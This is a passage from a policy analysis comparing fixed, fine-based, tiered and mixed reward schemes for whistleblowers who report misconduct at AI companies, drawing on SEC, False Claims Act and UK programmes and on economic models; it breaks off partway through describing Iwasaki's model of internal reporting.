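The British government is considering rewards for tips to the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major economic crime. *'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the consultation, open until 8 January 2027, covers caps on these rewards. Jo Mackie, a lawyer who strongly opposes the plan, argues that people will always question a paid whistleblower's financial motives. An early fixed payment might partly meet this objection. If the authority has paid the whistleblower before the trial and owes nothing more, a defence lawyer can't tell the jury that the witness will profit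 from a conviction. WHIP loses some of this benefit because the whistleblower could still receive a larger reward afterwards.

### Bug bounties

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. The company typically publishes a price list with several tiers, for example $500 for a minor flaw, $5,000 for a serious one and $50,000 for one that lets an attacker take over the system. Whoever finds a flaw sends instructions for reproducing it, and the company's engineers follow them. If the flaw is real and nobody has reported it before, the company assigns it to a tier and pays.

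A price list is technically a severity-based payment that rises in steps, but it keeps much of the predictability of a fixed payment. An AI regulator could publish a similar list, with one price for a late filing, a higher one for a false statement about a test and the highest for hiding evidence of a serious danger. Whistleblowers would dispute which tier their report belonged in, but they wouldn't have to predict a fine.

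Reports of misconduct are harder to check than the software flaws reported through bug bounties. A company can often reproduce a flaw within days, but a regulator checking a claim that managers agreed to hide a result would need documents, witnesses and the power to demand both. A company running a bug bounty also usually wants to hear about flaws, because attackers might otherwise find them first. It might not want to hear that its own managers had misled the public, and it would be a poor judge of how serious that was. AI companies can reasonably run bounties for faults in their models, but rewards for reporting the companies' own misconduct need an outside payer.

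## Payments that rise with severity

An authority that pays more for more severe misconduct needs a way to measure severity. Most programmes use the amount they collect from the violator, as the SEC does.

### How the SEC sets an award

The SEC's programme dates from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. All the whistleblowers in a case share an award of 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC has collected, so they get nothing if the violator never pays. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved staff a lot of time, but received no money because the SEC had not yet collected any.

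Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 per cent of what it collects if that comes to no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing to count against them. Thirty per cent reaches $5 million when the SEC collects about $16.7 million. According to Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, around 75 per cent of past awards were $5 million or less.

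In larger cases, officials pay a higher percentage for information that was central to the case, for help in understanding documents and finding witnesses, and for exposing harm that is still going on. They can also raise the award if the whistleblower used the company's internal reporting system. They lower it for unreasonable delay, for taking part in the misconduct, or for interfering with the company's compliance system. In fiscal 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four for participation. Outside the presumption, officials can't cut the percentage just because the award would be large.

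Under these rules, the award doesn't always rise with the fine. A whistleblower with a clean record would normally get $4.8 million from a $16 million case, but only $3 million from a $20 million case if officials set the award at 15 per cent.

In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone who reported a company for misleading investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). SEC awards are 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, so the SEC probably collected between $170 million and $500 million.

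### The fall in SEC awards

Awards that size are rare, and the yearly totals have varied widely. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), and those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
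| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Almost the same number of people received awards in 2024 and 2025, so the fall in total payments between those years came entirely from smaller awards. Critics blame the SEC. Wang quotes Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, who calls small awards and overly technical denials self-defeating. Smoak also thinks the agency has become less generous, though still committed to the programme. But a few very large cases dominate the totals. One award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 figure, and by August 2026 three people had received almost 90 per cent of that year's money. Without the percentages paid in each case, it is hard to tell whether a low total reflects a less generous SEC or the lack of a very large case that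 year.

Future awards depend on the fines the SEC is imposing now. The SEC (2026) announced orders worth $1.095 billion for fiscal 2026, but a court treated $235 million of that as already satisfied in a separate case, leaving $860 million. Even if every case had come from a tip and every violator paid in full, awards of 30 per cent would total only $258 million.

### The False Claims Act

Awards under the False Claims Act also rise with the money recovered. A whistleblower receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government takes over the lawsuit and 25 to 30 per cent if the whistleblower's own lawyers pursue it. The Act generally makes violators pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties, so awards can be very large.

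False Claims Act settlements and judgments reached a record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, and whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 new suits, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion came from whistleblower suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026). The total includes judgments under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, so some of the money may never be paid.

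In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the private suits violate the constitution's rules on appointing officers. An appeals court threw out that ruling in September 2026 but sent the case back for the judge to consider two other constitutional objections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). A legislature that let AI insiders sue on the government's behalf would face the same legal risk, which a programme run by a regulator, like the SEC's, would avoid.

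### Why the reward must be smaller than the sanction

Suppose a regulator paid $500,000 for proof of a violation that carried a $200,000 fine. The owner of a small AI company could break the rule on purpose, have a friend report it, pay the fine and split the remaining $300,000. Setting the reward as a percentage of the fine prevents this. At 30 per cent, the pair would pay $200,000 and get back $60,000. The percentage has to apply to money collected, because otherwise the company could go bankrupt without paying while the friend kept the reward.

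A large AI company is unlikely to invite a scandal for a few hundred thousand dollars, so collusion by the company itself is mainly a risk with small firms. Collusion between employees is more plausible, because their employer pays the fine. One engineer could leave a bad test result out of a required filing and another could report it, and they would profit even if the reward were a small share of the fine. Rules about whistleblowers who took part in the misconduct have to address this case. The SEC refuses awards to people convicted of a crime related to the misconduct, as Nyreröd and Spagnolo note, but that only helps if investigators discover the plan.

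Keeping the reward below the fine also makes a bribe possible. If a company expects a $10 million fine and the insider expects a $3 million award, any payment in between leaves both better off than a report would. VoxEU, an economics website, describes a model in which an employee reports wrongdoing internally and the managers involved buy the employee's silence before the authorities find out. There is some evidence that companies use stock options as a subtler bribe. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite a study by Call and colleagues, which found that companies grant more options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances. Extra equity would be easy to disguise at an AI company, where equity already makes up about half of many engineers' pay. However, the company would have to bribe everyone who knew, and someone who took the money could still report later.

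### Do these programmes deter fraud?

Deterrence is hard to measure because a fraud that never happens leaves no record. A study by Leder-Luis (2020), which Nyreröd and Spagnolo consider one of the most rigorous on the subject, got round this problem by using records of claims paid by Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. It tracked Medicare's spending on the kinds of care involved in four large whistleblower cases under the False Claims Act. It then compared this spending with a "synthetic control", an estimate of what spending would have been without the case, based on similar kinds of care that no whistleblower had targeted.

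Over the first five years, the four cases deterred more than $18 billion of spending, on average 6.7 times the value of the settlements. Public spending on whistleblower cases under the Act was about $108.5 million in 2018. The $18 billion excludes other frauds that people may have abandoned for fear of being caught, so the full effect could be larger. But these were big cases that ended in settlements, and the typical suit must deter much less. The study also measured the effects of the lawsuits, not whether the whistleblowers needed as much as 15 to 30 per cent to bring them.

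Other researchers have looked for changes in company behaviour after Dodd-Frank. Raleigh (2020) studied the profits that executives and other insiders made from buying shares in their own companies, since unusually high profits can be a sign of illegal trading. These profits fell, relative to those of other insiders, at companies that had lobbied against the whistleblower rules, and the pattern was similar at companies with weak internal reporting systems. Companies with more to hide would plausibly lobby harder and change more, but companies that lobby may differ in other ways, and Dodd-Frank changed many other rules at the same time. Wiedman and Zhu (2018) found less aggressive financial reporting after the Act, and Amir and colleagues (2018) found that a reward programme in Israel deterred tax evasion.

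Laboratory results are more mixed. Nyreröd and Spagnolo report that in an experiment by Abbink and Wu, rewards strongly deterred illegal deals when participants met only once but had limited effects when they dealt with each other repeatedly. AI researchers and their managers may work together for years, which is closer to the repeated dealings.

Detection also seems to improve. In another study by Call and colleagues, cited by VoxEU, enforcement cases over financial misreporting started sooner and ended in larger penalties when a whistleblower was involved. Some of the difference could be because whistleblowers are drawn to the worst frauds.

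Nyreröd and Spagnolo roughly estimate that the average SEC tip brings in $60,498 in sanctions and costs $2,263 to process. Even if the SEC would have recovered 90 per cent of that anyway, the tip would still add about $6,050, which is more than the processing cost.

The evidence that large rewards deter financial fraud is fairly good, but it is less clear how much of it applies to AI. Nobody keeps a record of hidden safety tests, so researchers can't look for a drop in them the way they can with Medicare claims. And the deterrence in these studies came from laws with very large penalties, which AI laws may not have.

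### Objections in Britain and elsewhere

In their 2014 note opposing rewards, Britain's financial regulators said there was "as yet no empirical evidence" that incentives brought in more or better disclosures. VoxEU calls this incorrect, citing Dyck, Morse and Zingales's 2010 study of corporate fraud. The regulators did overlook that evidence, although it concerned fraud against the US government rather than tips to a financial regulator. Most studies of Dodd-Frank came after the note.

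Some American critics argue that the programmes achieve little. Filler and Markham calculated that whistleblower cases produced only about 5 per cent of the money the SEC recovered between 2012 and 2016. Nyreröd and Spagnolo reply that cases take years, so most tips from that period had not yet produced a result, and that the whistleblower office employed only about 30 of the SEC's 4,301 staff. The second reply is weaker, because the enforcement lawyers who turn tips into cases work outside that office, so the programme uses more than 30 staff.

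Others accept rewards but think the largest are wasteful. *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs*, a proposal by the law firm Akin Gump to change the False Claims Act, argues that $15 million is enough to persuade anyone to sue. That would cover the engineer in the earlier example, who needed $6.7 million, but not if the engineer were risk-averse or had a 1 per cent chance of an award. The SEC considered a soft cap of $30 million in 2020 and rejected it. South Korea's experience with cartel informants also counts against low caps. According to Nyreröd and Spagnolo, its competition authority raised the maximum reward from $19,000 in 2002 to $2.8 million in 2012, partly because smaller rewards had brought in fewer reports than it wanted.

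British policy has changed a lot since 2014. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, launched a scheme that pays informants 15 to 30 per cent of the extra tax it collects because of their tips, if that tax is at least £1.5 million. This is close to the American formula, and the Serious Fraud Office consultation could lead to a second scheme.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. VoxEU suggests that Europe resists rewards partly because authoritarian governments there paid informants to report on their opponents. A few member states do pay for tips about cartels, with Hungary and Slovakia offering capped rewards of around $100,000. Lockhart reports that Australian parliamentary inquiries rejected rewards on ethical and cultural grounds in 1989, 1994 and 2009. A fourth inquiry recommended them in 2017, but the political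 will to adopt them has stalled.

### Fines as a measure of AI severity

Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine works well when the fine reflects the harm, but neither of the two most prominent AI laws guarantees that. California's SB 53 bases its civil penalty on the severity of the violation but caps it at $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act caps fines for companies that make general-purpose models at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for banned AI practices at €35 million or 7 per cent. Neither law pays whistleblowers, but the table shows what a 10 to 30 per cent share of the maximum fine would be.

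| Law and company | Maximum fine | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, €500 million turnover | €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, €10 billion turnover | €300 million | €30 million | €90 million |
| EU banned practices, €500 million turnover | €35 million | €3.5 million | €10.5 million |
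| EU banned practices, €10 billion turnover | €700 million | €70 million | €210 million |

The Californian amounts are far too small for the engineer on $557,000 a year. Even with a 50 per cent chance of an award, the engineer would need $1.3 million, which is more than the whole fine. Copying the SEC's rules in full would be worse, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and the fine for a single violation of SB 53 cannot exceed $1 million.

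The maximum European fines are large enough, but a regulator may impose much less, and whistleblowers would have to guess how much less. The maximum also depends on the size of the company rather than the danger. If two companies hid the same alarming test result, the insider at the one with twenty times the turnover could receive up to twenty times as much. This makes some sense if the larger company's model has more users, but a small company's model can be just as useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.

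Near misses are harder to reward. Suppose a company's safeguards against biological misuse fail completely for a month after release, and by luck nobody exploits the gap. Investors and the government lose nothing, and the company may not have profited from the failure. Financial penalties depend heavily on these gains and losses. Of the $1.095 billion that the SEC obtained in fiscal 2026, $752 million (69 per cent) was improper profit that violators had to give up, with interest. An AI regulator using similar methods might find almost nothing to collect. Under SB 53 it could fine the company for failing to follow its own published safety framework, but the fine would be small if the framework promised little. If the company broke no rule, there would be no fine, even though the same failure might have killed thousands of people if luck had been slightly worse.

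Legislators could raise the fines. AIWI's proposed penalty of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue would allow a fine of $100 million on a company with revenue of $10 billion, and so a reward of $10 million to $30 million. That would make rewards large enough, but it would do less to raise rewards for reporting near misses, because courts and officials tend to base fines on visible damage.

### Tiers based on harm or risk

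A regulator could instead use a price list like those of bug bounties. One possible version, with invented sums, looks like this:

| Tier | What the report proves | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A late or incomplete filing with no bearing on safety | $20,000 |
| 2 | A false or missing safety statement | $300,000 |
| 3 | Hidden evidence that a model could contribute to a catastrophe | $3 million |
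| 4 | The same, for a model already released or stolen | $10 million |

Under this scheme, the insider who reported the month-long safeguard failure could receive $10 million if managers had concealed it, even if nobody was hurt and the fine was small. The legislature could borrow definitions from existing laws such as SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

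Such a definition is hard to apply. Two experts might agree that misuse of a model could cause $10 billion of damage, but one might put the chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. The expected damage would be $100 million or $1 million, and neither expert could easily prove the other wrong. It would be easier to base payment tiers on facts, such as whether the model crossed a danger threshold in the company's own safety policy, whether managers knew, and whether the model was already available to the public. Companies might respond by setting vaguer thresholds, so the regulator would need standards of its own.

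Someone also has to assign the tier. Enforcement staff know the case best, but they might choose a low tier to save money or a high one to make their work look important. A government testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, has more technical skill but relies on cooperation from the companies it would be judging. Independent experts could sit on a panel, but many of the best qualified have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The most workable arrangement is probably for enforcement staff to establish the facts and a small panel with strict conflict-of-interest rules to choose the tier.

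Moving from tier 2 to tier 3 is worth $2.7 million, so the panel would have to give written reasons and allow an appeal to different people. This would be difficult when the evidence describes how to make a weapon, because the whistleblower's lawyer might not be allowed to see it. The company would also want a say, because a published finding that it had hidden a catastrophic risk could cost it far more in lawsuits than the fine. Keeping the tier confidential and inadmissible in other cases would give the company less reason to fight it. Lockhart notes that legislators can choose whether to let whistleblowers challenge award decisions in court, and that choice would matter a great deal if payments were tiered.

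Tiered payments also need a budget, since a tier 4 report might bring in a fine of only $1 million. The US anti-money-laundering whistleblower programme at first relied on Congress to set aside money for awards each year, and Nyreröd and Spagnolo note that the law creating it provided none. Congress added a dedicated fund and a 10 per cent minimum award in 2022. An AI regulator could put all its fines into one pool and pay awards in every tier from it, much as the SEC pays its awards from a fund that violators finance.

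A $10 million reward for a violation with a $1 million fine also breaks the rule against paying more than the sanction. A company is unlikely to stage a violation under SB 53, because the law's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Two employees could still stage one, so claims in the higher tiers would need especially close checks on who caused the problem.

### The temptation to wait

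If the reward grows with the harm, an insider may earn more by letting the harm grow. Suppose a report today would lead to a $5 million fine, and the same report a year from now to a $10 million fine. Under the SEC's rules, an insider who reported now would normally get 30 per cent, or $1.5 million. Waiting a year would count as a delay, and officials could cut the percentage. At 20 per cent, the insider would receive $2 million, more than for reporting now. At 10 per cent, the award would be only $1 million. Because the lowest percentage (10) is a third of the highest (30), the penalty for delay can cancel out growth in the fine only up to a factor of three.

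Competition between insiders provides a second check. The False Claims Act bars later suits that copy the first one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* explains, and the SEC considers timing when it divides an award. Leder-Luis argues that this race makes waiting risky. The risk grows with the number of people who know. If each colleague who knows has a 10 per cent chance of reporting within the year, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three colleagues and 88 per cent with twenty. In the example above, the $2 million award for waiting would then be worth about $1.46 million on average with three colleagues, almost the same as the award for reporting at once, but only $240,000 with twenty. Only a handful of people might know about a suppressed AI safety test, so competition would only weakly discourage waiting in the cases that matter most.

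Minimum thresholds make waiting more attractive. With a $1 million threshold, a whistleblower who reports a violation that would bring a $900,000 fine earns nothing, but one who waits until the fine would reach $1.1 million earns at least $110,000. A penalty for delay can't remove that incentive unless it reduces the award to zero.

AI laws create a similar problem because a false safety statement isn't a violation until the company publishes it. An engineer who sees a manager drafting one and warns the regulator might stop it from being published, and would then earn nothing. If the engineer waits until the statement is public to report it, the reward could be $100,000 to $300,000 under SB 53's maximum fine. The SEC's rule against unreasonable delay might not apply, since the engineer could report promptly once there was a violation.

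Tiers can deal with this better than fines can. The regulator could base the tier on the danger that existed when the insider first had good evidence, and ignore any later harm, so that waiting would not increase the award. It could also pay in full for a report that stopped a violation, if documents showed that managers had decided to go ahead with it.

It is unclear how often people wait for money. The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025, but most of those employees may have delayed out of fear rather than to get a larger award. At least 67 per cent of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but few of them could have earned anything by waiting. A strict deadline, such as losing the whole award after 90 days, would stop people from holding out for a larger fine. It would also deny an award to an engineer who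 spent four months finding a lawyer and sorting out a visa before daring to report.

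## Fixed, severity-based and mixed payments compared on the same cases

Applying several payment formulas to the same reports shows who would gain and who would lose from each. Take four invented reports:

- **Misleading statement.** A company published a misleading safety statement, which carries a $1 million fine.
- **Hidden test.** A company concealed a test result showing that its model was dangerous. The model harmed nobody, and the law sets no fine.
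- **Chip exports.** A company exported AI chips illegally, which carries a $100 million fine.
- **False accusation.** Someone claims, knowing it to be untrue, that a company hid a dangerous test result and lied about it in a safety statement. If officials believed this, they would fine the company $1 million.

The four formulas, also invented, work as follows:

- **Fixed.** The regulator pays $250,000 once officials confirm the report.
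- **Share.** The regulator pays 20 per cent of the fine once it has collected the money.
- **Tiers.** Once officials confirm the report, a panel assesses the risk. The regulator pays $100,000 if the risk is low, $1 million if it is serious and $5 million if it is catastrophic.
- **Mixed.** The regulator pays $100,000 once officials confirm the report. When the case closes, it tops this up to 20 per cent of the fine collected. The total is at least $300,000 if officials still believe the report, and at most $10 million.

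The chances are guesses. Officials confirm half of the true reports about the statement and the chips, and 40 per cent of those about the hidden test, which are harder to prove. They collect a fine in 40 per cent of statement cases but only 30 per cent of chip cases, because a company facing a $100 million fine will fight harder. They wrongly confirm 5 in every 100 false accusations, but discover the lie in 3 of those 5 before imposing a fine. The panel puts the statement in the lowest tier, the chips in the middle one and the hidden test in the highest, along with the false accusation if officials believe it.

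Each cell shows the payment, the chance of receiving it and the resulting average.

| Report | Fixed | Share | Tiers | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | $250,000 × 50% = $125,000 | $200,000 × 40% = $80,000 | $100,000 × 50% = $50,000 | $300,000 × 50% = $150,000 |
| Hidden test | $250,000 × 40% = $100,000 | $0 | $5 million × 40% = $2 million | $300,000 × 40% = $120,000 |
| Chip exports | $250,000 × 50% = $125,000 | $20 million × 30% = $6 million | $1 million × 50% = $500,000 | $10 million × 30% + $300,000 × 20% = $3.06 million |
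| False accusation | $250,000 × 5% = $12,500 | $200,000 × 2% = $4,000 | $5 million × 5% = $250,000 | $300,000 × 2% + $100,000 × 3% = $9,000 |

### Which violations each formula brings in

The engineer in the earlier example expected to lose $668,400 by reporting. The next table shows which of the three real violations they would report, depending on how much they would give up to see the violation reported.

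| Moral value of reporting | Fixed | Share | Tiers | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | Chips | Hidden test | Chips |
| $300,000 | None | Chips | Hidden test, chips | Chips |
| $600,000 | All three | Statement, chips | Hidden test, chips | All three |

The fixed payment persuades only people who were close to reporting anyway. It might discourage some of them, since crowding out is most likely when the expected award is small. The mixed payment does no better than the share unless the insider has strong moral motives, because its $300,000 minimum is too small to persuade anyone else to report the hidden test. Insiders probably feel more strongly about a hidden danger than about a misleading statement, so both formulas may do somewhat better on the hidden test than the table suggests.

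The large awards are big enough even for a cautious engineer. On the earlier assumption that each doubling of wealth is worth the same, an engineer with $2 million would need an award of about $2.9 million to report the hidden test and about $5 million to report the chip exports. The second figure is higher because the larger fine is less likely to be collected.

### Certainty, speed and disputes

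An insider promised a share of the fine has to guess how large the fine will be, and the possibility of a settlement makes the award harder to predict. If the regulator accepted $40 million from the chip exporter to end the case quickly, the award would drop from $20 million to $8 million, and the whistleblower would probably have no say in the deal.

Publishing a reward percentage may not guarantee payment. According to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Department of Justice Criminal Division Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, officials have sole discretion over awards under the Justice Department's corporate programme, and whistleblowers can't appeal. Whistleblowers also have to spot the result of their own case on the department's website and file a claim within 90 days.

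The fixed payment is the quickest of the four. Tiers take longer because the panel has to meet and the whistleblower may appeal. The share is the slowest, because the whistleblower has to wait until any appeals are over and the regulator has collected the fine. The mixed payment provides $100,000 early, but that is only about nine weeks' pay for an engineer on $557,000 a year.

Tiered payments leave the most room for dispute because the highest tier pays $4.9 million more than the lowest. A whistleblower could plausibly argue that the chip-smuggling case belongs in the highest tier because the chips might be used to train a catastrophic model. If the reward is a share of the fine, the regulator and the company have that argument instead, over the fine.

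### Cost to the payer

Suppose in one year a regulator receives 20 reports like the misleading statement, five like the hidden test, two like the chip exports and ten false accusations. It would expect to collect $68.2 million in fines, but only $8.2 million in a year without the chip cases.

| Expected awards | Fixed | Share | Tiers | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year | $3.4 million | $13.6 million | $14.5 million | $9.8 million |
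| Without the chip cases | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $13.5 million | $3.7 million |

With the share, the regulator always keeps 80 per cent of what it collects. With tiers, it would need $5.3 million from other sources in a year without chip cases. The table unrealistically assumes that the same reports arrive under every formula. A formula that led to one extra chip case could pay for itself many times over.

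According to *The Price of Private Enforcement Under the False Claims Act* (Kwok, 2011), a percentage reward draws out more valuable information but can reduce what the government keeps if the percentage is high. A regulator that raised the whistleblower's share from 20 to 30 per cent would have to collect 14 per cent more in fines to keep the same amount. The lost revenue should matter less for AI, where the main purpose is to prevent harm, than under a law meant to recover stolen public money.

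### Temptation to report falsely

Under tiers, the false accusation is worth $250,000 on average, more than an honest report of the misleading statement is worth under any of the four formulas. Under the mixed payment, it is worth only $9,000, because most of the money comes late, which gives officials time to discover the lie.

But a liar can choose what to allege. If the liar accused the company of illegal chip exports and had the same chances of being believed, the accusation would be worth $400,000 under the share, $203,000 under the mixed payment and $50,000 under tiers. Under the fixed payment it would be worth $12,500, the same as the original lie, so the liar would gain nothing by exaggerating. The real chances are probably lower, since a company facing a $100 million fine would contest the evidence fiercely.

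*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* models how rewards interact with penalties for lying and with the courts' standards of proof. When the risk of retaliation is severe, the scheme needs larger rewards and larger penalties for fraudulent reports. It also works only if the legal system is accurate enough. AI insiders have a lot to lose, so a scheme for them would probably need both large rewards and reliable fact-finding.

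### What would change the ranking

The ranking depends heavily on the fines. For the misleading statement, the share is worth more than the fixed payment once the fine exceeds about $1.6 million. For the chip exports, the share is worth less than the middle tier if the fine is below about $8.3 million. Real fines are often above $1.6 million. *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the programme's first award, which was $1 million in a case with a $3.28 million criminal fine. A 20 per cent share of that fine would have been $656,000.

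The hidden test case shows the largest reversal. Suppose the legislature made it an offence to hide such a test result and adopted AIWI's proposed penalty, so that a large company faced a $100 million fine. If officials collected the fine in 30 per cent of cases, the whistleblower's share of it would be worth $6 million on average, three times the highest tier. So the main argument for tiers is much weaker if the law imposes large fines for concealment.

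Tiered payments, by contrast, depend on accurate ratings. Suppose the panel sometimes underrates a hidden test and puts it in the lowest tier. Going by money alone, the engineer would still report if the panel rated at least 32 per cent of hidden tests correctly. The cautious engineer would need at least 73 per cent to be rated correctly. Overrating reports would cost the regulator money. If the panel put one misleading statement in ten in the highest tier, the average award for those reports would rise from $100,000 to $590,000, and the yearly cost of the 20 reports would rise from $1 million to $5.9 million.

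The share doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because officials who misjudge a violation's severity will also set the wrong fine. But the company can challenge a fine that is too high, and has an obvious reason to. Nobody has the same reason to challenge a rating that is too high, unless the company fears the publicity.

### Experiments and formal models

No published experiment appears to directly compare a fixed reward with a percentage of the sanction, for AI companies or any other industry. Beri and Baker recommend a share for AI whistleblowers without comparing it with a fixed sum.

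Schmolke and Utikal, who found that rewards increase reporting, came closest to comparing fixed and severity-based payments, but they tested two fixed sums. They divided 505 participants into groups of five and gave each person 100 points. One player could gain 20 points and give another player 20 by making a third lose 40. A player who reported this paid 6 points and then received no reward, 10 points or 50 points, depending on the treatment. Other treatments used fines or a command. The player who received the report could take points from the wrongdoer, but the size of that punishment didn't affect the reward. The larger reward was worth only €2.50, and reporters were certain to receive it. Researchers could cheaply repeat the game and pay the reporter a percentage of the points deducted from the wrongdoer.

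Schmolke and Utikal also describe experiments on cartels. In one by Apesteguia and colleagues (2007), a cartel member who reported the others received the fines they paid, which is a severity-based reward of 100 per cent. Participants formed many cartels and prices stayed high. In a repeated game run by Bigoni and colleagues (2012), adding a reward deterred fewer cartels than leniency alone, but members reported one another so often that prices fell. The reporters in these games were offenders, so the results apply mainly to AI insiders who helped with the misconduct.

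The closest formal comparison is by De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*. It isn't about AI, and it assumes that nobody makes false reports. An employer decides whether to hire a worker and then whether to break the law. The worker reports if the reward exceeds the personal cost of reporting, which varies from worker to worker. Larger rewards deter crime, but they also discourage employers from hiring people who might report them. In the simplest version, the best single reward satisfies

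G × s = h / (1 + k)

Here G is the chance that the worker reports at that reward, s is the fine and h is the harm. The last term, k, measures how strongly hiring reacts to rewards compared with law-breaking.

Suppose the harm is $10 million, the fine is $8 million and k is 1. The expected fine should be $5 million, so 62.5 per cent of workers have to be willing to report. If workers' costs of reporting are spread evenly between zero and $2 million, the best reward is $1.25 million. If the fine rises to $9 million, the best reward falls to about $1.11 million, because each report deters more. If the harm rises to $12 million and the fine stays at $8 million, the best reward rises to $1.5 million.

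When only the fine changes, a reward set as a share of the fine moves in the opposite direction from the best reward. The equation also implies that if fines always rose in proportion to harm, the best reward would be the same for every violation. On this account, a fixed payment suits violations whose fines are in proportion to the harm, and a larger payment suits violations like the hidden test, where the fine is far too small for the danger.

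According to De Mot and Mungan, the best reward in Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, by contrast, rises with the employer's gain from breaking the law and doesn't depend on the harm. Givati assumes that the government can observe this gain. An AI regulator probably couldn't, since it is hard to estimate how much a company earned by releasing a model a month early.

De Mot and Mungan also compared rewards based on the employer's gain with rewards based on the worker's value to the employer. The second kind always did better, because the regulator could keep the expected fine below that value and so avoid discouraging hiring. Salary is a rough measure of the worker's value. A reward of two years' pay, or $1,114,000 for the engineer, would also roughly match what the engineer stands to lose. But De Mot and Mungan concede that direct evidence of employers avoiding potential whistleblowers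 is hard to find. AI companies also compete so hard for engineers that the effect may be small.

A third model, in Nan, Tang and Zhang's *Whistleblowing bounties and informational effects*, shows that larger rewards make each tip less informative, because people with weaker evidence also come forward, but make the absence of a tip more informative. Suppose one company in ten is hiding a dangerous result. With a small reward, insiders report 30 per cent of the guilty companies and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. With a large reward, they report 80 per cent and 8 per cent. The chance that a reported company is guilty falls from 77 to 53 per cent, but the chance that an unreported one is guilty falls from 7.3 to 2.4 per cent. A regulator with few inspectors might value being surer that unreported companies are innocent. The researchers suggest larger rewards at firms more prone to fraud, according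 to a summary by HKUST (2024), the Hong Kong university where Tang works.

### What each part of a mixed payment does

The up-front sum shortens the wait, but officials have to decide whether a report is true before the case ends. They may struggle to recover the money if they are wrong.

The later share keeps the strong incentive to report large violations. It also leaves the whistleblower with money at stake during the investigation, which encourages cooperation but gives a defence lawyer grounds to attack the whistleblower's credibility.

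The floor protects whistleblowers when the fine is small or there is none. It raises the award for the misleading statement from $200,000 to $300,000, and it would matter more if the share had a $1 million threshold, as in the Justice Department's corporate programme. But the regulator needs another source of money to pay the floor when there is no fine, and two employees could profit by staging a violation that costs nobody anything.

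The cap saves $10 million on the chip exports without deterring even the cautious engineer. But once the fine is expected to pass $50 million, the whistleblower gains nothing by helping investigators prove more. A taper, which pays a lower percentage above a threshold, avoids this. The Justice Department's corporate programme lowers the percentage above the first $100 million, and its largest possible award is $50 million. An AI regulator could pay 20 per cent of the first $40 million and 3 per cent after that. The whistleblower in the chip-export case would then receive $9.8 million, almost the same as under the cap, and every further million in fines would still add $30,000.

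The mixed payment would still be weak on the hidden test. The regulator could add a second, higher floor of $3 million for proof that a company concealed evidence of a catastrophic danger. Reporting the hidden test would then be worth $1.2 million on average, enough to persuade the engineer without any moral motive, and just enough for the cautious one. The false accusation would be worth $63,000, still far less than under tiers. Expected awards would rise from $9.8 million to about $15.8 million in the full year, and would exceed the fines in a year without chip cases.

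The higher floor would also require the panel to judge severity again, though it would only have to decide whether a case involved a catastrophic danger instead of choosing among three tiers. Beri and Baker warn that AI companies could use a very generous programme as an excuse to resist other rules, such as audits, and suggest that expanding gradually may work better. A regulator could start with the up-front sum, the share and the lower floor, and have the panel rate closed cases as a trial. If panel members usually agreed about which cases involved a catastrophic danger, the regulator could then introduce the $3 million floor.

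## How rewards change internal reporting, and who should be eligible

The payments compared so far all go to people who report to a regulator. An employee can also warn the company's own compliance office, usually sooner and with less evidence, and a company that listens may stop the misconduct before it harms anyone. If only external reports earn money, employees may stop making internal ones. American business groups attacked the SEC's programme on this ground, and Britain's financial regulators had the same worry in 2014.

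### Iwasaki's model

Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, shows that a reward for external reports can increase internal reporting too, up to a point. The model has one company, one employee and three stages:

1. The employee sees that a violation is coming or under way and decides whether to tell the compliance office. If told, the office takes steps that make the violation less profitable.
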